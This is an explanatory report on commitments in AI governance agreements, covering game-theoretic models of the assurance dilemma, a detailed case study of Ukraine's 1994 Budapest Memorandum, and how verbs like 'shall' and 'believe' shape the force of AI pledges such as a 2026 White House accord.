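# Binding commitments and verifiable assurances in AI governance agreements

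## What does a party that accepts limits on its AI need to be assured of?

AI governance agreements set out how AI developers or states will build, train and use AI systems. Some require little of a party, such as using a shared form to report accidents, while others require it to limit its own AI work. Suppose the United States and China each agree to stop their companies from training any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. American officials can find out what happens in American data centres, but at first they know only what Chinese officials tell them about Chinese ones. Chinese officials have the same problem with American data centres. If one side keeps to the limit while the other secretly exceeds it, the side that complied may not find out until it is well behind.

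Politicians already cite the risk that a rival will continue as a reason not to pause AI development. When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice president, whether the United States would consider a pause in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes his answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma". Even when a deal would benefit both sides, each needs a way to know that the other will keep its word.

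Companies have the same problem with each other. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, yet the proposals their heads made in September 2026 depend on rivals joining in and, to some extent, on regulation. One of these companies, Anthropic, has since taken a small step alone, delaying the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January (La Nación, *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). Anthropic's chief executive still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company can probably accept a six-week delay without knowing what its rivals are doing, but it would need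 to know much more before it accepted a ceiling for several years.

### Four needs

The restrained party is the developer or state that accepts a limit on what it builds, trains or deploys. It needs assurance that others are holding back too, that nobody will attack or coerce it once it is weaker, that the benefits others promised in return will arrive, and that inspectors will not use their access to steal its secrets.

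Most writing on AI agreements starts from a party's need to know that the others are limiting their AI too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance, gives the usual reason. A state that limits its AI while others don't could put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse if it cannot trust them to do the same.

The size of that disadvantage is open to dispute, at least for a country in the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If the leader slows, the follower has less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Gan (2026),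 in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes the same effect in an economic model, in which a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan takes the 12-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it does not independently support ChinaTalk's estimate. In any case, a lead protects a country that stops only for a limited time, and a follower that stops while the leader continues has no such protection.

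A party could also be in danger from a stronger state even if everyone complies. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the claim that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They reason that this could be true only if superintelligence undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. A state that had agreed to stop short of superintelligence would then have little left to deter an AI-holding state (one that has, or can direct, frontier AI and the computing power to train it). It would have to rely on that state's promise not to exploit its advantage, and even a sincere promise might be broken if power shifted or intentions changed.

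*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme to study why such promises are hard to make believable. A threat works only if the target believes that it can avoid the punishment by complying. Very severe and credible threats can fail because the target expects to suffer either way. In an AI agreement, a state that shows it can punish a country for breaking the ceiling also shows that it could do the same to a country that complies.

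Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that states could receive subsidised access to the best AI models in exchange for not developing such models themselves. The timing is a problem for the recipient, because it gives up its own development at the start and gets access later, from a supplier that may be able to switch it off.

Finally, inspection can hurt the party that submits to it. To show that no data centre has trained a model above the ceiling, a state must let outsiders learn what its chips have been doing, which may reveal how its models work or what it uses them for. Gan cites the scholars Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten security. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expect some chip owners to reject any device that reports their activity to outsiders. More inspection provides better evidence of restraint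 but also exposes more sensitive information, so a party cannot simply ask for as much inspection as possible.

### Promises of different strength

An assurance is a stated intention or promise that gives the recipient no consequence to trigger if the other side breaks it. For example, the Chinese government gives an assurance if it announces that it intends to respect the ceiling. A guarantee defines a duty, such as conducting no training run above a stated amount of computation before a stated date, and includes a consequence that follows a breach or that the recipient can trigger.

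Whether a commitment is legally binding is separate from whether it comes with a guarantee. The parties to a politically binding commitment intend to keep it, but it creates no legal duty. A legally binding commitment creates a legal duty even if no court or other body can enforce it. So a treaty that sets a ceiling but provides no consequence for a breach is legally binding but offers no guarantee. Two governments could also agree to suspend chip sales if a pledge with no legal force is broken, which would give the recipient a guarantee.

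A credible commitment is a promise that others believe a party will keep. The commitment problem is the difficulty of reaching an agreement when a party will later have reason to break it and nothing stops that party. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between future AI systems, traces much conflict between nations to this problem, following standard theories of international relations. In these theories, two states fight or spend heavily on arms even when both would prefer a peaceful agreement, because neither can reliably bind itself.

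Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping to the agreement. Enforcement is how others respond to a breach, or what prevents one. The technical literature often treats the two separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers tools for detecting secret violations by states that might spend billions of dollars hiding them, but not enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which devices on AI chips would be used only for verification. States would respond to a breach by other means, probably including ceasing to comply themselves.

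Diplomats do not use "assurance" and "guarantee" consistently. In nuclear diplomacy, a positive security assurance is a promise to help a state that suffers or faces a nuclear attack. A negative security assurance is a nuclear-armed state's promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes the assurance in a threat ("if you comply, I will not harm you") from the reassurance of an ally ("I will defend you"), which many people would call a guarantee. The choice of word can matter a great deal, as it did for Ukraine in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum. "Assurance dilemma" also has two meanings, since Pauly uses it to describe how strengthening a threat weakens the promise not to punish those who comply.

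### The assurance dilemma in numbers

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe the dilemma of whether the other side will keep its word. A simple game can model this dilemma. Two parties each choose to show restraint or to race, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

| Payoff to a party that... | if its rival restrains | if its rival races |
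|---|---|---|
| restrains | 4 | 0 |
| races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must exceed 2/3. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses the term "minimum trust threshold" for this kind of figure. A party that is only 60% sure its rival will restrain therefore does better on average by racing, even though both parties like mutual restraint best.

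Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. The first name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post instead of chasing a passing hare. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains that players defect out of fear that the other will not cooperate. Mutual restraint is stable once both expect it, but so is mutual racing, and Gan's more elaborate model has the same two outcomes. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) mentions experiments in which most players of a single-round stag hunt settled on the better outcome, which is somewhat encouraging, although those players did not have their national security at stake.

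If the payoff for exploiting a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be the better choice only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a party that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by cheating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which parties race out of greed as well as fear, so trust alone cannot solve it.

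Whether real governments face the 3 or the 5 depends mostly on how dangerous they think racing is. Katzke and Futerman argue for something like the 3. They say a race to superintelligence could provoke a war, end in loss of control over the system, or concentrate so much power at home that a democracy would not survive, so a state should prefer mutual restraint even to being ahead. They accept the racing advocates' premise that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. A government that expects AI to be very useful and fairly easy to control has no reason to accept their conclusion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same dependence in its own game. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, mutual safety comes out ahead only if the maximum risk that unsafe play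 builds up exceeds about 13%.

### What verification and enforcement change

If the tempting payoff stays at 5, each detected breach carries a penalty of 3, and inspectors detect half of all breaches, then the expected penalty for racing is 1.5. Racing is now worth 0.5 + 3*p*, and restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds 1/2.

In this calculation, verification sets the detection rate, enforcement sets the penalty, and the deterrent is their product. Without a penalty, even perfect detection leaves the payoffs unchanged. With a penalty of 3, racing remains the better choice at any level of trust if the detection rate is one third or less, and restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does if the rate is above two thirds.

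Verification can also raise *p* itself, because a record of clean inspections is a reason to believe that the rival is restraining. Quick verification changes the payoffs too, since a party that discovers a breach early can resume its own work, so it loses less and the cheat gains less. Suppose that the exploited party then gets 1.5 instead of 0, and the exploiter gets 3.5 instead of 5. The threshold is again 1/2, this time without a penalty. All of this depends on breakout time, which is the time a party needs, once it starts to violate the agreement, to gain an advantage that the others can no longer undo. Gan expects the time available for a response to shrink during a pause, because computing power keeps growing and a secret programme can catch up faster. In his worked example, an agreement to pause can hold for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it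 cannot hold at all if monitoring costs twice as much. These figures follow from assumed inputs and are not a forecast.

The other three needs affect the payoff from mutual restraint, which is 4 in this game. The payoff is lower if the restrained party expects coercion later, doubts that the benefits will come, or fears for its secrets. If it drops from 4 to 3, restraint is no longer the better choice at any level of trust, even with the penalty and the inspectors in place.

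### What the game leaves out

Real parties meet more than once, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, since each side can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating. In the version with the payoff of 5 and no penalty, a party that cheats gains 1 point once, then loses 2 in every later round if its rival never restrains itself again. Each side therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But repetition helps little if a successful breakout is decisive, because there may be no next round.

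Because there are more than two parties, each also needs more confidence in every rival. Suppose that one rival that races is enough to leave everyone else exploited, and that rivals decide independently. A party that needs 2/3 confidence that all its rivals will hold back then needs about 82% confidence in each if there are two, and about 90% in each if there are four.

Inspectors also sometimes accuse a compliant party wrongly. Suppose this happens one time in ten, and the party receives the same penalty of 3. Restraint then lowers its payoff by 0.3 on average, and the trust that restraint requires rises from 1/2 to 4/5.

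The game also has no option to withdraw from the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expects signatories to want a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in most fields. It also warns that an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. But a party that may lawfully withdraw at short notice can do so and start racing without breaching the agreement, so it never incurs the penalty of 3.

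## What was Ukraine promised when it gave up nuclear weapons?

On 5 December 1994, at a summit in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member except five forgoes nuclear weapons, and agreed to give up those on its territory. It had sent the last warhead to Russia by June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. People who contrast assurances with guarantees usually have this case in mind. A state that agreed not to build the most powerful AI could likewise come to depend on the promises of stronger states.

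### What Ukraine held

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) lists 176 intercontinental missiles able to carry 1,240 warheads, 44 heavy bombers, and about 1,900 strategic warheads in all, considerably more than Britain, France and China had together. Ukraine also had some 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads. Pifer, an American diplomat, took part in the negotiations and later served as ambassador in Kyiv, so he is well informed but not neutral.

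Ukraine could not freely use these weapons. Under an agreement of December 1991, the Russian president needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to order a launch. Moscow and Kyiv both later said that neither could fire the missiles in Ukraine on its own. But Ukrainian troops ran the missile bases, and in autumn 1993 American officials discovered that only Ukrainians were guarding the stored warheads. The Russians had removed the firing devices from these warheads. The Americans thought Ukraine might be technically able to gain sole control of launches, though they considered Russian warnings about this overstated.

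Keeping the arsenal would also have cost Ukraine certainly billions of dollars, and perhaps tens of billions. Soon after independence, officers of the missile force told Ukrainian officials that it would require, among other things, a launch-control system, a supply of tritium (a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time) and a way to be confident in the warheads without a test site. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life by the late 1990s. The government never mentioned this review in public, perhaps because doing so would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

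### What it asked for and what Washington refused

Ukrainian officials accepted that they would have to give up the weapons, but they wanted something in return. They asked who would protect the country's territory afterwards, who would pay for the uranium in the warheads and for dismantling the missiles and silos, and how and where the dismantling would happen. Protecting the territory was the hardest of these issues. In July 1993 the Russian parliament voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the largest city in Crimea, had Russian federal status. That month Borys Tarasyuk, Ukraine's deputy foreign minister, went to Washington and proposed a treaty on security guarantees.

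American officials strongly resisted giving Ukraine security guarantees. James Baker, the secretary of state in 1992, at first feared that if Ukraine received security promises, other former Soviet republics would ask for them too. He changed his mind when an adviser pointed out that the United States could repeat promises it had already made. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's approval, so their officials planned a politically binding document. As Pifer recalls, they kept to the word "assurances" because "guarantees" implied the kind of commitment that NATO allies had. Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* quotes Pifer's blunter explanation from 2014: "we were not prepared to extend a military commitment."

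Ukraine did better on the material terms. In January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the strategic warheads by supplying fuel for its power stations. Within ten months, Ukraine was to send Russia at least 200 warheads and receive fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling, and Russia later agreed to write off $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt for the tactical warheads it had already collected. Ukrainian experts could watch Russia dismantle the strategic warheads.

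This exchange worked, with some delays. It had a monthly schedule, and each side could check what the other had delivered and hold back its own next shipment. Ukraine had used such leverage before, in March 1992, when President Kravchuk suspended the transfer of tactical warheads because he had no proof that Russia was dismantling them. Within about a month, Moscow agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling. The security promises had no such schedule and had to last indefinitely. After June 1996, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold if Russia broke its promises.

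### The six clauses

The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) contains the six short clauses that the four leaders signed in Budapest, in all three languages. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, traces the first five clauses to existing commitments, including the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a declaration on European security that most observers regard as only politically binding.

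| Clause | What the three powers promised | Where the promise came from | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Helsinki Final Act | Russia's acceptance of the borders without a condition |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, and never to use weapons against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | UN Charter, which is legally binding | Nothing |
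| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests | Helsinki Final Act | Nothing |
| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffers aggression, or a threat of it, in which nuclear weapons are used | Assurances to all non-nuclear NPT members | Nothing |
| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state | Assurances to all non-nuclear NPT members | Nothing |
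| 6 | To consult, together with Ukraine, if a question arises about these commitments | No earlier source | The whole clause |

The first clause dropped a condition that Russia had placed on its recognition of Ukraine's borders. In the agreements that dissolved the Soviet Union, Russia had recognised those borders only within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics. Russia wanted to repeat that condition in 1994, but Ukraine refused. The clause's "existing borders" therefore included Crimea whether or not Ukraine stayed in the association.

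Clause 4 concerns only aggression in which nuclear weapons are used, so an invasion with tanks and conventional missiles does not trigger it. People often think it is broader, and Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, describes it as a promise to go to the Security Council after an armed attack. The clause repeats an older promise to states that renounce nuclear weapons, a subject the Security Council took up in a June 1968 resolution reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Security Assurances* (2026). Even after a nuclear attack, the three powers would only have to seek action from the Council, where any permanent member can veto it.

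Negotiators added the consultation clause in the second half of 1994. Pifer writes that it was very important to Kyiv, which wanted a way to bring Washington and London into its disputes with Moscow. But the clause sets no deadline for a meeting and no next step if a party stays away. Under the memorandum's assurances, a conventional attack on Ukraine would therefore lead, at most, to consultations.

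Ukraine could also rely on two things outside the text. Tarasyuk and Pifer recall that American negotiators promised orally to take a strong interest in any Russian violation and to respond to it. According to Soldatenko, there is no public information about who made the promise or what response they had in mind. Pifer thinks the response should include military aid. The Ukrainian parliament also recorded that it would treat an attack by a nuclear power as grounds for leaving the NPT. Ukraine could do this without another country's help, but it would then have had to build its own weapons.

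### "Assurances" and "guarantees"

The English title has "security assurances". The Russian title has *garantii* and the Ukrainian title has *harantii*, and both words mean "guarantees". The closing line gives the three versions equal validity, so neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian text is merely a translation of the English. (The United Nations' French version also has *garanties*, but it is only a translation.)

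According to Pifer, this happened because "guarantee" and "assurance" both become "guarantee" in Russian and Ukrainian. American officials noticed the problem in January 1994, when the three delegations met in Moscow to check that the English, Russian and Ukrainian versions of the Trilateral Statement matched. They stated for the negotiating record that "guarantee" in the Russian and Ukrainian texts was to mean the same as the English "assurance". The other two delegations confirmed that they understood it the same way.

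Soldatenko, a Ukrainian lawyer, argues that the languages did allow a choice. Russian has *zavereniya* and Ukrainian has *zapevnennia*, both closer to "assurances". He thinks the parties probably used different words on purpose, so that Kyiv could present the document as a treaty while the others could still call it a political deal.

The understanding reached in Moscow also concerned the Trilateral Statement, which the presidents signed eleven months before the memorandum. The statement set out the same promises, so it is reasonable to think that the negotiators still meant the same thing by them in December. It is less clear that the Ukrainian parliament did. In November 1994 it approved membership of the NPT on the condition that the nuclear states provide "security guarantees" by signing an "international legal document". That phrase replaced "memorandum" after some members worried that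 a memorandum meant little more than that the parties had sat and chatted. Soldatenko believes that parliament would probably have rejected a text containing the Ukrainian word for "assurances". The difference was publicly known, though. WISE International's *NPT and East Europe*, which seems to date from just before the signing, cites Western diplomats who denied Ukraine's claim to have won new guarantees.

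The three versions differ in other ways too. The Ukrainian text "enters into force" on signature, a phrase typical of treaties, while the English and Russian texts only "become applicable". In English, the three powers reaffirm an "obligation" in clause 2 and a "commitment" in clauses 1, 3, 4 and 5. American lawyers probably kept the stronger word for clause 2 because it repeats a duty in the UN Charter that was already legally binding. The Russian and Ukrainian texts each use one word in all five clauses. International law's rules for reconciling conflicting versions could not have made the memorandum a defence pact, because "assurances" and "guarantees" appear only in its title and none of its six clauses, in any language, commits anyone to defend Ukraine.

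### Crimea and the full-scale invasion

Russia and Ukraine first came close to a clash in 2003, over Tuzla, a small island between Crimea and the Russian mainland. The Ukrainian diplomat Oleksandr Chalyi reports that Kyiv invoked the memorandum's consultation clause and that informal talks with the Russians and Americans helped settle the crisis. According to other accounts, Ukraine decided not to invoke the memorandum. In 2009, the United States and Russia jointly confirmed that the assurances would remain in effect, according to Josh Cohen in the *Kyiv Post*.

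Five years later Russian forces took control of Crimea, and Russia annexed it. President Putin argued that Ukraine had undergone a revolution and become a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. The Russian government also said it had never promised to force any part of Ukraine's population to stay in Ukraine. Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, later claimed that the memorandum's only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

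None of these arguments is convincing. Lavrov's claim leaves out most of the text, including the promises to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force, which Cohen quotes against him. A change of government does not normally cancel a state's agreements, and in clause 1 Russia accepted Ukraine's borders without reference to who governed it. The argument about the population might have some merit if Ukrainians had organised the vote themselves, but the vote in Crimea followed a Russian military takeover.

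The consultation clause proved of little use to Ukraine. President Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference on 19 February 2022 that Ukraine had requested consultations three times since 2014 without success, and that he was now making a fourth and final request. According to Hoffman, no consultations took place. Russia invaded five days after the speech.

The Security Council could not help either. Clause 4 did not apply because Russia was not using nuclear weapons. Ukraine could still bring the invasion to the Council, as any state can, but Russia is a permanent member and can veto any action against itself. In an interview with Pankieiev, *Commitments to Ukraine in Budapest Memorandum are legally binding*, Mariana Budjeryn, a scholar of Ukraine's disarmament, says the war has shown that the institutions founded after the Second World War are inadequate when one of their core members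 is the offender.

The United States, Britain and others imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine money and arms, while ruling out direct intervention. Hoffman therefore goes too far in writing that no mechanism to impose costs on Russia ever materialised. The costs were heavy, but governments decided on them case by case, and nothing in the memorandum required them to. When Russia planned each attack, it had to guess how large the penalty would be, and it may well have guessed too low.

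### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same promises from the same three powers on the same day. War on the Rocks notes that France and China, the other two nuclear-armed members of the NPT, offered separate assurances. Belarus had 81 mobile missiles, and Kazakhstan had about 1,410 warheads, including those on 104 of the heaviest missiles in the Soviet arsenal.

Belarus had given up its weapons by November 1996, and later took pride in having set no conditions. In 2013 its government complained that American sanctions broke the memorandum's promise not to use economic coercion. The United States replied that the sanctions targeted human-rights abuses and other illicit government activities, and that the memorandum was not legally binding. Like Russia, it played down the document when another party invoked it. In February 2022 Russian troops entered Ukraine from Belarusian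 territory, and by June 2023 Russian tactical nuclear weapons had arrived in Belarus. The Belarusian defence minister justified their return by citing the "non-fulfillment of the security guarantees" of 1994.

Nobody has invaded Kazakhstan. In June 2022, President Tokayev sat beside Putin at a forum in St Petersburg and refused to recognise the Russian-backed breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine. Within a day, a senior member of the Russian parliament said that without friendship and partnership, "everything is possible, as in the case of Ukraine". Kazakhstan sends about 80% of its oil exports through Russia by pipeline. It has never officially accused Russia of violating the Ukrainian memorandum, and it tries to stay on good terms with Russia, China and the West.

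Hoffman concludes that the same kind of agreement failed in three different ways, but the evidence from Belarus and Kazakhstan does not fully support this. The Belarusian government chose to side with Russia, and no foreign guarantee of its borders would have stopped it. Kazakhstan has kept its territory so far, although it is hard to credit the memorandum. The comparison does show that three countries with the same promises fared very differently because of their relations with Moscow.

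### Was it legally binding?

The dispute is partly about how to decide whether an agreement is a treaty. Some lawyers look for what the parties actually intended, while others give priority to the text and the circumstances of its signing. A document called a "memorandum" can still be a treaty, since international law allows a treaty to have any name.

Soldatenko sets out the case for considering the memorandum a treaty. The Ukrainian text says it "enters into force", wording that the International Court of Justice has treated as a sign of a binding agreement. Ukraine's parliament insisted on a legal document before it would join the NPT, and Kyiv published the memorandum among its treaties. Ukraine also registered it with the United Nations in October 2014, and neither Washington nor London objected. The UN secretariat holds that registration cannot turn a document into a treaty, but in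 a case between Somalia and Kenya the court counted registration and a long absence of objections as evidence of a treaty. The title of the Budjeryn interview states that the commitments are legally binding.

American negotiators, however, told their counterparts that they intended only political commitments, and their lawyers checked the English wording with that in mind. Russia calls the memorandum a political declaration that created no new legal duties. Even the Ukrainian parliament referred to the memorandum's "political obligations" in 2010, when it was asking for something stronger. Soldatenko concludes that the parties deliberately left open whether the memorandum was legally binding, because otherwise they could not have agreed.

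Whether the memorandum was legally binding would have made little difference in 2014 or 2022. The UN Charter already obliged Russia not to use force, and Russia broke that obligation. A binding memorandum would also have made the promises on borders, economic coercion and consultation legal duties, but the text names no court to rule on a breach and no penalty for one.

### Could Ukraine have had a guarantee?

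The United States would almost certainly not have promised to fight for Ukraine. Both administrations had ruled out even a treaty. John Mearsheimer, an American scholar who opposed Ukraine's disarmament, predicted in 1993 that no state would give it "a meaningful security guarantee". Ukraine also could not credibly threaten to keep the weapons for long, because they would have been so expensive to maintain. When Kravchuk had second thoughts in January 1994, President Clinton warned him that backing out would badly damage relations with the United States. Pifer, writing three years before Russia seized Crimea, recalls that few people in the 1990s expected a major military clash with Russia, so a defence promise may have seemed less urgent than it does now.

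Still, Ukraine had some leverage. By holding out, it won the wording on borders, the consultation clause and payment for the tactical warheads. It might have got more by asking for something between an assurance and an alliance. The parties could have set a deadline for meeting after a complaint, or agreed in advance on sanctions or arms deliveries if one of them used force. These terms would not have committed American soldiers, though Russia might have refused them.

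Responsible Statecraft argues that Washington did not deceive Ukraine, because its diplomats stressed the difference between "assurances" and "guarantees" throughout. That seems right about the negotiators, but the choice of word mattered mainly as a sign of how little Washington was willing to do. Ukraine was left exposed because the clauses provided no penalty, and changing the English title to "Memorandum on Security Guarantees" would not have added one. Automatic sanctions would have protected Ukraine better, even if the English text had still said "assurances".

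Verification would not have helped much either, because nobody needed inspectors to detect the invasion. Whether the promise could deter Russia depended on the penalty Russia expected. A defined penalty might not have deterred Putin, who accepted very large losses, but it would have let Ukraine judge in 1994 how much the promise was worth.

Soldatenko nevertheless defends the memorandum as better than nothing. The parties could sign it only because it was vague, and governments have since cited it as a reason to isolate Russia and arm Ukraine. They had other reasons to do both, so it is hard to tell how much the memorandum influenced them. Budjeryn and Umland (2021), in *Damage Control*, stress the harm beyond Ukraine. The memorandum explicitly tied Ukraine's security to the NPT, so when Russia broke the memorandum, other states had less reason to trust the bargain behind the treaty. Hoffman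 applies the same lesson to Iran and Libya.

### The talks of 2024 to 2026

Ukrainians have largely lost faith in the deal. Hoffman cites polls in which about 30% of respondents wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994 and 73% wanted to restore them in December 2024. That month the foreign ministry called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness" and said it would accept no substitute for full NATO membership. Just Security also explains why Ukrainians are reluctant to make peace with Russia without an "ironclad" security mechanism.

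Ukraine has since signed 28 bilateral security agreements. Its June 2024 agreement with Lithuania refers to "security guarantees" in English but specifies that they cannot replace NATO membership. Officials describe the 28 agreements as supplements to NATO membership.

The word "guarantees" is now also common in the peace talks. According to Lieven and Episkopos (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, Putin agreed with President Trump in Alaska in August 2025 that Ukraine is entitled to substantial, binding guarantees from Western states. In late January 2026 the parties were still negotiating their contents. Lawfare compares Ukraine's present efforts with those of the 1990s, and the terms could be just as vague. *Ukraine's Security Guarantees*, from the Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian think tank, defines guarantees as commitments to provide security assistance, including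 military protection, normally in a legally binding treaty, but adds that the term sometimes covers mutual promises not to attack. In that looser sense, a document could again be titled "guarantees" and contain little more than Russia promised in 1994.

Even with a treaty, Ukraine would have reason to doubt that Western states would fight Russia in a future war, because they have declined to do so in this one. In the Kyiv Post, Pifer outlines a possible three-part package, beginning with a continued supply of Western weapons, enough to make Russia's losses in another attack unacceptably high. Ukraine would already have those weapons if Russia attacked again, whatever its partners then decided.

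## How do wording and translation change what an agreement requires?

Two of the three versions of Ukraine's memorandum had "guarantees" in the title, but no clause let Ukraine trigger a penalty when Russia attacked. What a clause requires depends first on its verb. If two governments write that each "shall" keep its AI training runs below a ceiling, they accept a duty, whereas with "should" they agree only that doing so would be a good idea.

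### From "shall" to "believe"

One way to compare verbs is to ask what a party would have to do to break the sentence.

| Wording | Effect | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Each party *shall* keep its training runs below the ceiling | Creates a duty, which is legal if the document is | One run above the ceiling |
| Each party *will* keep its training runs below the ceiling | Makes a promise, which diplomats often mean as political only | One run above the ceiling |
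| Each party *should* keep its training runs below the ceiling | Makes a recommendation | Nothing, because a party may decline advice |
| Each party *intends* to keep its training runs below the ceiling | Reports a plan | Only proof that the party never had the plan |
| The parties *believe* that training runs should stay below the ceiling | Reports an opinion | Only proof that they never held it |

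Governments take differences in wording seriously. In December 2015, the final draft of the Paris climate agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American officials objected because this new legal duty might have needed Senate approval. Just before the conference adopted the agreement by consensus, the organisers changed the word to "should" and presented the change as a technical correction.

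A verb's legal effect depends partly on the document it appears in. Even "shall" creates no legal duty if the parties intend the document to be purely political. "Will" is less predictable, since British officials use it in memoranda to avoid a legal duty, while in an American commercial contract it usually binds as firmly as "shall".

The other words in a sentence also affect what it requires. One clause of the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, says that the head of the federal budget office "shall determine" within 30 days whether any grant programmes have money for developers of AI that finds security flaws. The clause names an official, sets a deadline and uses a firm verb, and the president can dismiss an official who ignores it. But it requires the official only to reach a conclusion, so he could comply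 without spending any money.

Many international statements on AI don't go even that far. The signatories of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, "affirm a shared vision" and "express our desire" to promote innovation. The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, a statement on AI supply chains, begins similarly, with "affirm", "recognize" and "believe". These documents may show which governments want to work together, but it is hard to imagine how a signatory could breach such sentences.

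### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits:

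1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people want) during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

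These would be substantial duties if the companies had accepted them, but the sentence that introduces the four layers begins "we believe each company should". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former negotiator of security agreements with companies for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment, says that any government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had failed to comply. The article finds "will" only near the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices. This is the accord's firmest commitment, and meeting once every two years might satisfy it.

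The accord's closing lines state what the signatories will do, as well as an opinion about what companies in general should do. They describe the controls and audits as critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the commitment has no date, so a company that had appointed no auditor by 2028 could still claim to be committed to appointing one.

The accord also leaves its main terms undefined. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky objects that it neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it doesn't specify the auditors' qualifications, what makes them independent, how they should test, whom they should report to, or whether the public will see the results. The accord also doesn't specify what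 the board committee should do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

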